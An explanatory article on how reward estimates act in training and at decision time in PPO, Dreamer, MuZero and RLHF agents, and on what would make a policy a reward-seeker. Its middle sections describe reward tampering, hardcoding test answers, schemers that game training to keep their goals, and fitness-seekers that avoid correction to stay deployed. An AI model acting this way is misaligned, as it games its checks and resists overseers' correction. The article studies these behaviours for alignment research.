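# Reward estimates in training and at decision time in actor-critic and imagination-based agents

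## Rewards, value estimates and the parts of an agent that are deployed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, a training process scores the result with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Researchers have used this method to build programs that play Go and video games, to control robots and to shape chatbots' answers. Many of these agents contain networks that learn to predict reward, but they use the predictions at different times. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for training language models on human feedback, the predictions help to correct the agent during training and are not used afterwards. Dreamer, an agent for games and robots, practises inside a learned simulation that includes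 predicted rewards. MuZero, a game-playing program, uses predicted rewards to search for each move before making it.

Does training with PPO or Dreamer produce an agent that chooses actions it believes will earn reward, even when the intended task calls for different ones? Does the answer change if the agent can still access a prediction of reward before it acts?

### A robot and a bin

Suppose an office robot's job is to put trash in a bin. The state is its situation at a given moment, which consists of where the robot is, where the trash is and whether its gripper is holding anything. Its actions are driving, closing the gripper and opening it. Its policy is the rule that chooses an action based on what it has observed. In current systems the policy is a neural network that usually outputs a probability for each action, so in a given spot the robot might close its gripper 90% of the time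 and drive on otherwise. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish.

The reward signal is the number that the training process assigns to what the robot did. Suppose the designers set it to −1 for every ordinary step, to discourage delay, and to +10 for the step on which a can lands in the bin. In a three-step episode, the robot closes its gripper on a can (−1), drives to the bin (−1) and opens the gripper (+10).

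Training aims at more than the next reward. It aims at the return, the sum of rewards from a given step onward, in which later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the return from the first step is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. From the second step it is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and from the last it is 10. Each return equals the current reward plus γ times the next return (−1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2), and many algorithms use this relation to learn before an episode ends. If the robot had wandered for two extra steps before finding the can, the return from the start would have been about 3.1. Real systems often use a γ closer to 1. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, set γ to 0.997 for DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer, so a reward about 230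 steps away still counts for half its value.

The same terms apply to chatbots. In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) treat the prompt plus the response so far as the state, and the next token (a word or part of one) as the action. The policy is the language model, and an episode is one complete response.

People disagree about what the +10 means. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay that also uses trash as its example, says most practitioners interpret reward as a statement of how good it is to have the trash put away. The essay argues that, in PPO and similar methods, reward instead strengthens whatever computations in the network led to picking up the trash. On this view, the +10 changes the robot's network, and whether the robot ends up caring about the number is a separate question.

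### The reward signal, the reward model and the value estimate

A sensor in the bin could produce the robot's reward signal, but nobody has a sensor that measures how helpful an answer is or how tidy an office is. For these tasks, developers collect human judgments, typically by showing people two results and asking which is better. They then train a network, called a reward model, to give the preferred result the higher score. Using those scores as the reward signal for a policy is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

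The reward model's score is therefore both an estimate of the people's judgment, which can be wrong, and the reward used to train the policy. If the model gives a high score to an office where the trash is hidden behind a curtain, training strengthens the habit of hiding trash, regardless of how the people would have judged the office after looking behind the curtain.

A value estimate predicts the return from a state onward, so it depends on both the rewards and how well the agent acts. Suppose the robot stands at the bin with a can in its gripper and misses half the time, and a miss gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode. The value of that state is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4.5, although no episode has a return of 4.5 from there. If the robot's aim improves with practice, the value rises towards 10, while the rewards for success and failure stay the same.

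In language models, the reward model and the value network are easy to confuse because developers often make one from a copy of the other. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a study of training a model to write summaries, starts the value network from the reward model's weights. In one sample summary, the reward model gave a score of 4.50 at the marker that ends the text, and the reward at every other token was only a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities. The value network has to predict the final return at every token. Halfway through a summary, its estimate is a forecast of how this particular policy will finish, and a different policy with the same half-summary would need a different estimate. The study's description of the value network as in effect a reward model for each token therefore fits the form of its output but not what the output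 predicts.

### What a policy, a critic and a world model compute

A policy takes the state, or the agent's own summary of it, and outputs probabilities over actions. A critic takes the same input and outputs a value estimate, but doesn't propose actions. Researchers call the critic a value head when it is an extra output layer on a shared network. An actor-critic agent has both a policy, also called an actor, and a critic. Some critics output more than a single number. In DreamerV3, the critic outputs a distribution over possible returns, and the algorithm takes the average.

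A world model predicts what happens next from a state and an action. Given the state "at the bin, can in gripper" and the action "open the gripper", a good model would predict a can in the bin, a reward near +10 and the end of the episode. Repeatedly feeding the predicted state back in with another action produces an imagined rollout, a sequence of states, actions and rewards that never took place.

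World models differ in how much of the agent's input they have to preserve. The DreamerV3 model, built by Hafner and colleagues, learns to reconstruct inputs such as camera images and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero's model, in which a representation network turns past observations into a hidden state, a dynamics network predicts the reward and the next hidden state, and a prediction network gives a policy and a value. The hidden state only has to support those predictions and doesn't have to allow the inputs to be reconstructed.

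In both systems, the predicted reward is trained to match the rewards the agent actually received, whereas a reward model in RLHF is trained to match human judgments. If the bin's sensor also fires when someone kicks the bin, an accurate world model will predict +10 for kicking. The term "reward estimate" covers all these learned predictions, whether a reward model's score, a world model's predicted reward or a critic's value.

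### Changing the policy or ranking the options

Suppose the critic's estimate at the bin is 4.5, and the robot opens its gripper and scores 10. The advantage is the difference between the score and the estimate, here 5.5. An actor-critic algorithm uses it to adjust the policy's weights so that opening the gripper there becomes more probable. After a miss, which scores −1, the advantage is −5.5, and the algorithm makes the action less probable. The reward estimate is used here only during training, to compute changes to the policy, so an engineer can delete the critic afterward without changing the robot's behavior.

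The robot could also use value estimates at decision time, by keeping its critic and a world model, computing a predicted return for each available action, and taking the action with the highest. Replacing the critic with a faulty one that rates the laundry basket above the bin could then make the robot put the very next can in the laundry, without any change to the policy's weights. With training-time use, the same faulty critic would have to distort many updates before the robot's behaviour changed, and removing it later would not undo the damage.

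A value estimate used only in training can still be computed while the agent is acting. DreamerV3 trains its networks while the agent interacts with its environment, so its critic may be running at the moment the agent chooses an action. The critic does not influence that action, but it affects later ones through updates to the weights.

The type of network also doesn't determine whether an agent estimates reward when it chooses actions. According to Liu and colleagues, most people who train with PPO deploy only the policy and don't save or release the critic's weights. Their own experiment kept the critic and used it to guide a search over possible continuations. One task was to give the sentence "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ..." a positive ending. The policy alone favoured "bad" as the next word, while the search with the critic favoured "person", although the policy's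 weights were the same in both cases. *Dream-MPC* (2026) uses Dreamer's parts in a similar way. Its planner rolls several candidate action sequences through the world model, adjusts each to raise its predicted return, and executes the first action of the best one. The terms "PPO agent" and "Dreamer agent" therefore describe how the weights were trained, but don't specify which parts are running.

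A policy network with no critic attached could still have learned to predict reward somewhere in its own layers. Even a complete list or diagram of the agent's running components would not show this.

### Background planning and decision-time planning

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, make a related distinction between decision-time planning and background planning for agents with a model. Planning here means working out what to do from possible futures before any of them has happened. Alver and Precup (2022) define both terms in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Decision-time planning computes a single action for the current state. The agent typically runs the model forward from that state, compares the predicted results and then discards those local estimates. Background planning uses simulated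 experience to keep improving a stored estimate for many states, well before the agent reaches them, so that choosing an action takes only a quick lookup. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that background planning does not immediately improve the agent's next decision.

Dreamer is a background planner. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes the series as training policies entirely through imagined rollouts. MuZero plans at decision time, and so does WebDreamer, despite its name. WebDreamer, which the same survey covers, is a system for operating web browsers in which a language model simulates the outcome of each candidate click before choosing one.

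Both terms describe the use of a model, so neither applies to PPO, which has no model and whose critic learns from what the policy actually did. PPO is still a clear case of training-time use. Other agents fall on different sides of the two distinctions. Dyna-Q, an early algorithm of Sutton's, plans in the background by using simulated experience to improve a table of values, one for each action in each state. When it acts, its planning is over, but it still ranks its options by a reward estimate, because it compares the table's values for the current state. Dreamer doesn't need to do this because it has a separate actor, whose weights were already trained using the estimates.

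Designers usually choose between decision-time and background planning based on speed and performance. Decision-time planning takes time before every move, which is practical in a board game but may not be in a fast video game. Alver and Precup compared the two styles and found that modern decision-time planners can perform as well as or better than background planners, both while learning and when transferring to new tasks. They did not examine whether either style makes an agent pursue reward for its own sake.

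### Which parts run when

The deployed policy here means every component that still runs when people use the trained agent. For PPO on a language model, this is just the language model. For Dreamer, it is the actor and part of the world model. Hafner and colleagues sample actions from the actor "without lookahead planning", but the actor takes its input from the world model, so the encoder (which compresses each observation) and the sequence model (which carries the memory of past steps) must also run. The reward predictor and the critic do not need to run.

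MuZero keeps all its trained parts when deployed, including its reward and value estimates. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran 800 simulated continuations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games, during both training and evaluation.

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest decision-time method for language models. The model writes n complete answers, a scoring network ranks them, and the user sees only the top one. The scorer is often a reward model, but Liu and colleagues used PPO's critic when they tested steering a text's sentiment, with n = 50. The procedure doesn't change any weights or require a world model.

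| Design | Runs in training | Runs in deployment | Where reward estimates act |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on a language model | Policy; critic; reward model or a fixed scoring rule; frozen copy of the original model | Policy | Training only |
| Dreamer | Actor; critic; whole world model, including the reward predictor | Actor; the world model's encoder and sequence model | Training only |
| MuZero | Representation, dynamics and prediction networks; tree search | The same networks and the search | Training and every searched decision |
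| Language model with best-of-n | Language model, by any training method; reward model, on human comparisons | Language model; reward model | Choice among finished answers; also training, if developers used RLHF |

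## What would make a policy a reward-seeker

Knowing which components run in a deployed agent tells us where reward estimates can affect its actions, but not what the agent is aiming for. A robot might carry cans to the bin because it learned to put trash away, or because it expects a reward of +10 from the bin's sensor. Both motives produce the same behaviour and the same score as long as the sensor works as intended, but they produce different behaviour once the robot discovers that a kick also sets off the sensor.

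A reward-seeker is a policy whose choices depend on its beliefs about what earns reward, so it pursues reward even when doing so conflicts with the task. A reward-seeking robot would start kicking the bin, and would go back to carrying cans if it learned that engineers had fixed the sensor. Researchers use several similar definitions, and some policies qualify under one but not another.

### Choosing reward over the task, or acting on beliefs about a grader

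Alex Turner, who wrote the essay about trash and reinforcement described earlier, calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In Turner's example, such an agent would rather receive the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat the pizza and receive no reward. The definition doesn't require the agent to represent reward explicitly or to run a search for it. In a later prediction about trained systems, Turner used a stricter standard, requiring the system to choose reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and to try to influence the reward signal itself.

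Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, instead define reward-seeking by what drives the choice. A policy is reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor in deployment. Reward-seeking can also vary with context. A chatbot might follow rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary conversation, yet reason about graders on programming tasks that resemble its training. A finding about one kind of input therefore doesn't establish what the model does on another.

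The definitions conflict on whether an agent trained on the racing game CoastRunners counts as a reward-seeker. The agent learned to circle endlessly, crashing its boat into targets for points, instead of finishing the race. It keeps getting reward without doing the task, so it fits the wording of Turner's original definition, at least within that game. Højmark and colleagues explicitly exclude it because it has no awareness of being scored. Turner's later standard would also exclude it, because it collects points without interfering with the scoring mechanism.

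The two definitions can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose a programming model believes that its grader prefers double quotation marks and its user prefers single ones. It writes double ones, but would never hand in a broken program for a higher score. Højmark and colleagues would count this as some degree of reward-seeking. Turner would not call the model a reward optimizer, because it would still choose the task over a higher score.

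Whether a small agent can count as a reward-seeker depends largely on what "belief" means. A Dreamer policy trained on one video game may contain nothing that resembles an opinion about graders. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, define an "X-seeker" as a pattern in an AI that favours the actions it believes will lead to X. They use "belief" in a less demanding sense, to predict behaviour from inputs, and don't claim that the network contains a distinct part that represents beliefs. In this sense, the robot "believes" that a kick leads to reward if its choices change in the right way when the evidence about kicks changes. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that the motive matters even when training scores are identical, because it can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment.

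### High scores, loopholes and tampering

High reward alone is weak evidence of reward-seeking. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, compares AIs to engineers who design widgets. One wants to make good widgets and another wants good performance reviews, and both can get excellent reviews. Carlsmith uses "training saint" for a model that, like the first engineer, directly pursues the thing being rewarded.

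A model can also score well by pursuing something that happens to coincide with reward. Carlsmith imagines a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins in an environment where nothing else is gold, and learns to collect gold things in general. If gold cupcakes later become easier to get than coins, the model collects the cupcakes instead and its reward drops. A reward-seeker that understood the scoring would have kept collecting coins, so this model isn't seeking reward, although its goal has generalised wrongly.

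Specification gaming means scoring well through an unintended solution, whatever the motive. The robot that hides trash behind a curtain and the boat are both examples. People often call this "reward hacking", but they also use that term for attempts to raise the reward number for its own sake, so a report of reward hacking may reveal little about the model's motive. A reward-seeker will exploit a loophole if it expects that to increase its reward, but a policy can also exploit one out of a habit that training happened to strengthen.

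Reward tampering is interference with the mechanism that produces the reward signal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this from gaming an intact reward function. It also distinguishes changing the reward function from corrupting the information it receives. The robot would do the first by rewriting the program that awards +10, and the second by holding a picture of a can in front of the sensor.

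Their running example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

R = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want a = 1 for diamonds and b = −1 for rocks, but the program starts out rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. Visiting the user's square corrects both numbers. Two other squares each reverse the sign of one number. An agent that maximises the reward it will observe sets both numbers to 1 and collects both diamonds and rocks. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it gets 2 per step, while the intended reward function would give 0.

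An agent can tamper without seeking a higher score, though. Everitt and colleagues describe agents that judge future states by their current reward function, not by whichever function will be in force later. One version anticipates that a correction would change its later actions, so it stays away from the user, keeps the faulty function and gathers rocks. Avoiding the correction counts as tampering under their definition, even though this agent has no interest in flipping the switches for a higher score. Conversely, a reward-seeker with no access to the switches might never tamper.

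*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* likewise treats reward tampering and the exploitation of proxy metrics as separate vulnerabilities. Language models trained in environments with these flaws often learned to exploit them, but neither kind of exploit is enough to establish a model's motive.

Maximising a value estimate is also different from seeking reward. A robot that acts on a faulty critic will keep putting cans in the laundry basket as long as the critic gives the basket a higher value than the bin. A reward-seeker that found out the critic was wrong would ignore it and pursue the reward.

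### Reward as an end and reward as a means

A policy could pursue reward for its own sake or because reward helps it get something else. Carlsmith draws this distinction within what he calls training-gaming, in which an AI understands its training process and deliberately tries to do well by some part of it. That part might be the sensor readings, the reward model's rating or the update to the weights. These are usually correlated in training, but once a policy can manipulate the readings or the rating, it could act very differently depending on which of them it pursues.

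Terminal training-gaming is like an employee enjoying good performance reviews for their own sake, while instrumental training-gaming is like an employee wanting good reviews in order to get a raise. Carlsmith calls an AI a "schemer" if it games training in order to gain power later, for itself or other AIs, for example by getting high reward so that training doesn't alter its goals. In Carlsmith's usage, a terminal training-gamer cares only about reward on the current episode, which is roughly the period over which training penalises the model for ignoring consequences. A model that wanted to maximise its reward over all time could have a reason to scheme.

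Højmark and colleagues count both terminal and instrumental reward-seekers as reward-seeking, since both adjust to beliefs about the grader whenever oversight is present. The two are hard to tell apart in a real model. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test in which a direct instruction conflicts with a hint about what will score well. Versions of OpenAI's o3 from late in training often followed the hint, but the post concludes that nobody can tell which kind of reward-seeking this was. Reading the model's reasoning doesn't settle the question because, according to Vivek Hebbar, whom the post quotes, instrumental reward-seekers think about reward just as often as terminal ones.

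One commenter on the post objected that a competent schemer wouldn't reveal itself over such an obvious lure. The reply was that a schemer could sensibly expect developers not to order expensive retraining over a minor offence in a toy test. Both arguments depend on what the model expected to happen if it was caught, which the test didn't isolate.

Alex Mallen argues that reward is only one of several things such a policy might pursue. The tendencies that reward strengthens in training shape what the model does in deployment. Mallen and Shlegeris call an AI a "fitness-seeker" if it pursues influence over behaviour in deployment, or something that closely leads to it, for its own sake. A schemer wants that influence to achieve a further goal.

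Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay by Mallen, describes three main types. The first seeks reward on the episode. The second seeks the return on its current action, which is the sum Gₜ of rewards from that action onward. If the only reward is undiscounted and arrives at the end, every action has the same return and these two types behave identically. They can differ if, for example, a supervisor adds a separate approval score to each action. A policy that seeks only the current action's return would then have no reason to protect the approval scores of its other actions.

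The third type acts to be deployed, and forgoes reward that would get it removed. Redwood Research suggests that a feature of PPO could favour influence-seeking policies over return-seeking ones. PPO limits how much one update can change an action's probability, usually to around 20%, so beyond a certain point a higher return brings no extra reinforcement. A policy that gambled for extreme returns could then be reinforced less than one that aimed at reinforcement itself. This argument about incentives is theoretical and doesn't establish that PPO produces either kind of policy.

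Turner's definition excludes a policy that gives up reward to stay deployed. The definition by Højmark and colleagues includes such a policy when it adapts to what it thinks testers or monitors approve of, because both count as graders under that definition.

An "honest test" could separate some of these motives. Developers would truthfully offer a model full control over its own weights and training process inside an isolated container, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A policy that cares only about reward on the episode should accept, even if that reveals its misalignment, while one that wants to be deployed should refuse, as should most schemers. The test works only if the model trusts the offer, and Redwood Research thinks it may well not. Mixed motives also complicate the result, and Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* attributes much of the danger to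 models that only partly seek fitness and are otherwise benign.

### Four policies and the observations that would settle them

A heating controller might earn reward for every minute a room stays between 19 and 21 °C. It turns the heater on below 19 and off above 21, and its score is perfect. To test whether it seeks reward, an experimenter could switch off training, move the rewarded range to 15–17 °C, give the controller whatever evidence of the change it can take in, and watch what it does. It will still heat the room to 19. If training stayed on, the new rewards could change the rule, and the controller would seem to have been seeking reward all along. The experimenter can also read the controller's whole rule and confirm that reward isn't in it. With a neural network, unchanged behaviour might only mean that the network failed to detect the evidence or discounted it.

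A programming model that hardcodes test answers is harder to classify. The program it writes returns the expected outputs without computing them. The model may have a narrow habit of copying expected outputs whenever it can see them, it may think the user only wants the tests to pass, or it may be trying to get a high score. Redwood Research puts rote hardcoding outside fitness-seeking in the first essay, but the later one includes hardcoding among the behaviours that increasingly resemble fitness-seeking. These positions are compatible if the same act can come from different motives.

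Convincing the model that these tests no longer count towards its score would help, because a reward-seeker should then shift its effort to whatever does count. But a helpful model might shift too, if it assumed that the user wants whatever the grader wants. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in preliminary experiments. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents about a coding style that EU law supposedly preferred. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

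Their solution is to set the grader against someone else. They train two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents the grader wants a certain feature and the user wants its opposite, and in the other's the preferences are swapped. If R is the share of programs with the feature, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants it, user doesn't) − R(user wants it, grader doesn't)

If the feature is hardcoding and the two rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that hardcodes purely out of habit would have a gap near zero, but so would a model that gave both parties equal weight, so the individual rates matter too. Højmark and colleagues convert the rates to log-odds before subtracting, so that small changes near 0% or 100% still count. On that scale, a rise from 1% to 5% is about twice as large as one from 40% to 60%.

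A model that flatters its grader only when it believes one is present may be a reward-seeker, or it may have learned a fixed reaction to anything that resembles a test. To distinguish the two, we can check what the model does when it believes that a grader is present and penalises flattery. A reward-seeker stops flattering, while a model with a fixed reaction carries on. Reasoning about the grader doesn't make a model a reward-seeker, because it can work out what a grader rewards and then ignore it. A poor score doesn't rule out reward-seeking either, because, as OpenAI notes, a model may correctly recognise an alignment test and still be wrong about which answer the test rewards. Even if the model stops flattering, that wouldn't show whether it wants approval for its own sake, and the result would apply only to situations in which the model thinks someone is grading. Applying Turner's definition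 would also require observing whether the model gives up the task itself to win approval.

The last policy is a planner that compares possible futures using a copy of the reward predictor that engineers froze at the end of training. It deliberately maximises a reward estimate, so it will kick the bin if the copy overrates kicking the bin. Carlsmith allows that a goal of this sort could be a form of caring about reward, and gives the example of a model that still acts in 2024 to satisfy the reward process of 2023. Such a model has less incentive to interfere with the current process. Engineers could classify the planner by changing what the sensor rewards and letting the planner observe the change, while leaving the frozen copy alone. If the planner switches to pursuing whatever the sensor now rewards, it is a reward-seeker in the sense defined above. If it still picks the futures that the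 copy rates highest, it isn't, because its choices don't depend on what earns reward now.

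## How the value head shapes a policy trained with PPO

PPO uses its critic only during training, so the critic can affect the deployed policy only through the policy's weights. How much it affects those weights depends on the update rule and on whether the policy and critic share layers.

### The policy gradient and the baseline

The policy's weights, written θ, determine the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the expected return fastest. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the paper that introduced PPO, give the usual estimate of it as an average over sampled steps:

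ĝ = average of ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) × Âₜ

The first factor is the direction that makes the sampled action more probable. The second factor, the estimated advantage, sets how far to move, and a negative advantage reverses the direction.

The simplest policy-gradient method has no critic and uses the return Gₜ in place of the advantage. It makes every action followed by a positive return more probable, including actions that did not help, and its gradient estimate varies widely between batches. Subtracting a baseline b(s), which depends on the state but not the action, can reduce this noise. The usual baseline is the critic's value estimate V(s), and subtracting it from the return gives an estimate of the advantage.

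On average, a baseline does not change the gradient at all, however inaccurate it is. For a fixed state s, the baseline contributes

E[b(s) ∇log π(a | s)] = b(s) Σₐ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s)

The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, so each term in the sum reduces to ∇π(a | s). This gives

b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) ∇Σₐ π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves the same result for baselines that also depend on earlier states and actions. The proof fails if the baseline b depends on the action being evaluated, because b then can't be factored out of the sum.

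Take a policy that chooses between two equally likely actions with rewards 1 and 0. It stores one number per action, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The derivative of log π with respect to the first logit is 0.5 when the policy samples the first action and −0.5 when it samples the second. Multiplying by the reward minus the baseline gives the gradient estimate for that logit:

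| Baseline | After the first action | After the second action | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | −4.5 | 5 | 0.25 | about 22.6 |

The true value of this state is 0.5, so a perfect critic removes all the noise here. A critic that outputs 10 leaves the mean estimate at 0.25, but it makes each estimate about 20 times too large and gives the one after the better action the wrong sign.

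A wrong baseline therefore doesn't teach the policy a wrong preference on average. But training follows individual samples, and each update changes what the policy will sample next. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied the same problem with a baseline of −1, which makes any sampled action more probable, including the worse one. Depending on the step size, 5%, 14% or 22% of 100 runs got stuck on the worse action. These runs used the natural policy gradient, which in this problem divides each update by the probability of the sampled action and so can take very large steps. Chung and colleagues prove a more favourable result for the ordinary gradient.

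They also tried three actions with rewards 1, 0.7 and 0. The baseline with the least variance sometimes led the policy to settle on the 0.7 action, while using the true value as the baseline led it to the best one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) likewise suggests that baselines may help more by keeping the policy from committing too early than by reducing variance. A critic can thus influence which policy training arrives at without biasing the expected gradient. In the failed runs, the policy locked onto an action it happened to sample early. The baseline was the same number for every action, so it contained no preference for the policy to copy.

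### How the critic's errors enter the update

PPO's critic usually has a second use, which is to stand in for rewards that have not arrived yet. The temporal-difference error compares the critic's estimates before and after a step:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The proof covers V(sₜ), which is a baseline, but not V(sₜ₊₁), because the next state depends on the action. Using the critic's estimate in place of later rewards is called bootstrapping, and it is how a critic's mistakes can bias the policy.

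Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues analysed, controls the amount of bootstrapping with a parameter λ between 0 and 1:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, only the first error remains, and the critic estimates all reward after the next one. With λ = 1, the intermediate value estimates cancel out and leave Gₜ − V(sₜ), the actual return minus a baseline, so an inaccurate critic adds noise but no bias. Any λ below 1 introduces some bias when the critic is wrong. "High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" (2015) describes bias as more dangerous than noise, because even with unlimited data it can lead the algorithm to a poor solution.

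Suppose the office robot is holding a can and is equally likely to drive to the bin or to the laundry basket. Driving has a reward of −1, and dropping the can then earns 10 at the bin and 0 at the basket. With γ = 0.9, driving to the bin is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and driving to the basket is worth −1, so the value of the starting state is 3.5. The critic's values for the starting state and the bin are correct, but its value for the basket is 12 instead of 0.

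| λ | Advantage of the bin | Advantage of the basket | Expected gradient on the bin's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 6.3 | −0.45 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | −3.96 | about 2.1 |
| 1 | 4.5 | −4.5 | 2.25 |

With λ = 0, training pushes the robot towards the basket, and more data would not help unless the critic changed. With λ = 0.95, the missing reward at the basket almost cancels the critic's error. In this example, training favours the bin for any λ above about 0.17.

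But the critic is also learning, and every can dropped in the basket produces a return of 0, which lowers its estimate of 12. The policy stays biased only if the error lasts long enough to affect many updates, or if the robot stops visiting the states that would correct it.

In simulated robot tasks, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues got the best results with a λ between about 0.92 and 0.99, and found that λ = 0 caused too much bias. The same setting has a different effect in language models, because their episodes can run to thousands of tokens with a single reward at the end. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to the company's training library, uses λ = 0.95 and γ = 1. For a token 100 places before the end, the final reward has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, in the estimated return. The critic's estimates at later tokens make up the other 99.4%, so in a long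 answer the training signal for early tokens depends mostly on the critic.

The guide describes several ways to keep those forecasts accurate. Developers can train the critic alone for some steps before the policy starts to learn. They can use λ = 1 for the critic's targets, so that it learns from complete returns, and a lower λ for the policy. They can also increase the policy's λ with response length, and the suggested setting gives 0.98 at 1,000 tokens and 0.998 at 10,000.

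PPO computes the advantages before it updates the critic on the same batch. If it updated the critic first and the critic fit the batch perfectly, every temporal-difference error would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the batch.

### Clipping and the value loss

PPO goes over each batch of experience several times, and repeated updates on the same data can change the policy too much. To limit this, it tracks the ratio ρ between an action's current probability and its probability when the batch was collected. The policy's objective is the average of

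min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â)

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits and ε is commonly 0.2. If an action had a probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage, the objective offers no further gain once the probability passes 0.6. With a negative advantage, the gain stops below 0.4. Taking the minimum means that the gradient remains when the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, so later passes can correct the mistake.

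PPO's clipping removes the incentive to change the policy beyond a limit set by ε, but does not strictly forbid it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that 0 was a random policy and 1 was the best result. The average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without any limit on the updates.

Clipping also weakens the guarantee that a baseline doesn't bias the expected update. The sign of the advantage determines whether PPO limits increases or decreases in an action's probability, and the baseline affects that sign. In the example with two actions, a baseline of 10 makes both advantages negative. The first gradient step is unaffected because every ratio is still 1, but in later steps a poor critic can skew the expected update even with λ = 1.

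The critic has its own objective, the value loss, which is the squared difference between V(s) and a target computed from the rewards in the batch. If the critic and the policy are separate networks, this loss changes only the critic. If they share layers, PPO maximises a combined objective:

policy objective − c₁ × value loss + c₂ × entropy

The entropy term discourages the policy from becoming too certain too early, and the developer chooses the weights c₁ and c₂. The value loss changes layers that the policy also uses to choose actions. A discarded critic can therefore have shaped the policy in two ways, through the advantages it supplied (one number per action) and through gradients that trained the shared layers to predict return.

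### The four networks of RLHF

Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation lists four models for RLHF: the policy, the reward model, the critic (which it calls the value model) and the reference model, a copy of the original policy. PPO computes advantages from the reward model's score, the penalties for departing from the reference model and the critic's estimates. It then updates the policy and the critic, while the reward and reference models stay fixed.

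*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this arrangement to build InstructGPT. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on pairs of ranked answers with the loss

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the preferred answer, y₂ is the other answer, and σ converts the difference in their scores into a probability. During PPO, the reward for a response was the reward model's score minus 0.02 times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for the response to the reference model's. OpenAI didn't discount later rewards.

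The critic started as a copy of the reward model. OpenAI used a reward model and a critic of 6 billion parameters each for policies of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the largest policy was about 29 times the size of its critic. Reward models with 175 billion parameters were less stable in training, which made them a worse starting point for a critic, and using them would have required much more compute.

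The critic and the policy were too different in size to share layers. The critic started with everything the reward model had learned about human preferences, but this knowledge could reach the 175-billion-parameter policy only as numbers attached to the tokens the policy had sampled.

Users receive only the policy, but the company that trained the critic can use it again. NVIDIA's library can load a saved critic's weights into a new PPO run, so the critic could also help to train the next policy.

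### Shared and separate networks

Choosing an action and predicting the return require different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent only has to recognise whether the current part is defective to act well, but to predict its return it also needs to know how many parts are left. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if one network does both and the value loss dominates, the shared layers may become good for predicting returns but poor for choosing actions.

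In *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020), Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues tried to get the benefits of sharing without this interference. Their method, PPG, trains a policy and a critic as separate networks with PPO. After every 32 rounds, an auxiliary phase trains a second value head, attached to the policy network, to predict the same returns, while a penalty keeps the policy's action probabilities close to what they were. This head is used only to train the layers beneath it, not to compute advantages or choose actions.

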